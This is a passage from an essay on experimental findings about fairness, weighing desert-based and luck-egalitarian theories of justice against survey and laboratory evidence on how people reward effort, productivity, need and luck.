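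A more serious problem is that much of the evidence fits both theories. A spectator who gives more to a productive worker may be rewarding contribution, or may assume that the worker tried harder. Brouwer and Mulligan also cite research showing that people feel more entitled to money they have earned than to windfalls, but they acknowledge that a luck egalitarian can explain this too, because windfalls may be outside people's control. Even when people reward a contribution, it may not be an economic one. Brouwer and Mulligan discuss a man who puts out a fire at a factory, and suggest imagining that he had saved a prison instead. If we still think he deserves payment, we may be rewarding a good deed rather than an economic contribution.

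Some evidence also favors the luck egalitarian view. In *Preferences for redistributive justice* (Chanel, Luchini and colleagues, 2025), participants voted on how to redistribute earnings. The largest group, though not necessarily a majority, wanted to compensate people for social circumstances and brute luck, but not for differences in effort or for gambles they had chosen. Dworkin makes roughly the same distinction.

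Inheritance is a problem for both theories because both support taxing it heavily as undeserved luck, and such taxes are very unpopular. Mulligan suggests that people would change their minds if opportunities were equal, because parents would no longer need to leave their children money to protect their prospects. He may be right, but if desertists can explain away an intuition as the product of an unjust society, so can luck egalitarians. They could say that people approve of rewards for talent because they grew up in economies that pay for it.

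### How far people let rewards go

People who believe that justice requires rewarding desert usually believe that it requires other things too. Allard and Cova report a 1999 survey of about 30,000 Europeans, in which 90 percent agreed that a just society must guarantee basic needs, 81 percent that it must recognise merit, and 65 percent that it must eliminate big differences in income. These answers seem to support Miller's view that desert is only one of several principles of justice.

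In particular cases, however, people's concern for need depends partly on whether they think the person deserves help. In one experiment, American participants imagined dividing a charity's money between two unemployed people, one whose employer had gone bankrupt and one who had lost a job through lack of effort. Conservatives and liberals agreed about helping the first. Both gave less to the second, though liberals gave that person more than conservatives did. The two groups differed less than they expected to.

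Allard and Cova tested whether desert could outweigh need altogether. They described a perfectly meritocratic society where jobs paid more if they required more effort and talent and contributed more. Basic needs cost $1,400 a month, but the minimum wage was $1,000. Between 58 and 66 percent of participants chose to raise it, many of them to $1,450, just enough to live on. In another version, $1,000 was already more than enough to live on, and between 36 and 50 percent still chose to raise it. So even when pay matched merit, most participants wanted a minimum wage that covered basic needs, and a large minority wanted a higher one.

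People make a similar choice when they don't know their own position in advance. In a 1987 experiment by the political scientist Norman Frohlich and colleagues, groups chose a rule for dividing money before learning which income each member would get. Of 29 groups, 25 chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and none chose to make the worst off as well off as possible. Allard and Cova point out that this doesn't refute Rawls, who was reasoning about idealised people rather than predicting what real people would choose. It does suggest that his difference principle is less intuitive than combining rewards with a guaranteed minimum.

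### What agreement can prove

Allard and Cova give several reasons why philosophers should take these findings seriously. Rawls thought that moral theory should start from the judgments people make, and then revise them in the light of competing principles. Many arguments also rest on a premise that the author finds obvious, so it matters whether anyone else does. And nearly everyone has had to decide what is fair, whereas few people outside philosophy have needed a theory of knowledge. This weakens the objection that philosophers' intuitions about fairness are better because they have thought harder about it.

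These are good reasons to count widespread judgments as evidence, but some judgments are better evidence than others. People who underestimate small advantages would presumably want to correct their decisions if someone showed them the error. So would spectators who want to reward what people would have done in equal circumstances but ignore what they know about those circumstances. But many of Andre's spectators continued to reward actual work even when they knew exactly what would have happened otherwise. Their judgment doesn't depend on missing information, so it is stronger evidence.

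A sceptic might accept that the intuition is stable but say that it is merely useful. Groups that reward contributors probably produce more, so people would tend to find such rewards fair whether or not anyone really deserves them. People needn't have this usefulness in mind, and spectators don't seem to. In the American and Norwegian experiment, they knew that the workers hadn't been promised any particular payment, so rewarding the more productive worker couldn't have encouraged the work. If the intuition exists because it is useful, it gives us a reason to keep rewarding contributions, but not much evidence that people deserve the rewards.

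The intuition might also be self-serving. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in richer countries are more meritocratic, as are richer people within countries. In the American and Norwegian experiment, highly educated Americans accepted more inequality than less educated ones, but there was no such difference in Norway. The MBA students also partly fit this suspicion, but they stood out mainly for tolerating inequality due to luck.

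Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the basic distinction between luck and performance. In both the United States and Norway, men and women, conservatives and others, and people with more and less education all accepted more inequality when it came from productivity. IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025) describes an experiment in which rich and poor respondents made surprisingly similar demands for redistribution, and both cared most about how much effort the poor had made. In the voting experiment by Chanel and colleagues, people with bad outcomes were more likely than others to vote in their own interest. Poor people may have absorbed a belief that suits the rich, but we would need evidence of how they came to hold it, since the same could be said of almost any belief that rich and poor share.

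Agreement also matters if the aim is to find rules that people can accept. Allard and Cova cite Miller's view that a theory of justice should be publicly justifiable, and a theory that almost everyone finds unfair is unlikely to meet that test. If all four growers agree that Cleo should get more for her extra hours, they have a good reason to adopt that rule, even if philosophers still dispute its foundation. But if Ana, Cleo and Dev think that Ana should keep 400 baskets and Ben disagrees, the three-to-one majority doesn't explain why Ana's gift should entitle her to twice as much as Ben gets.
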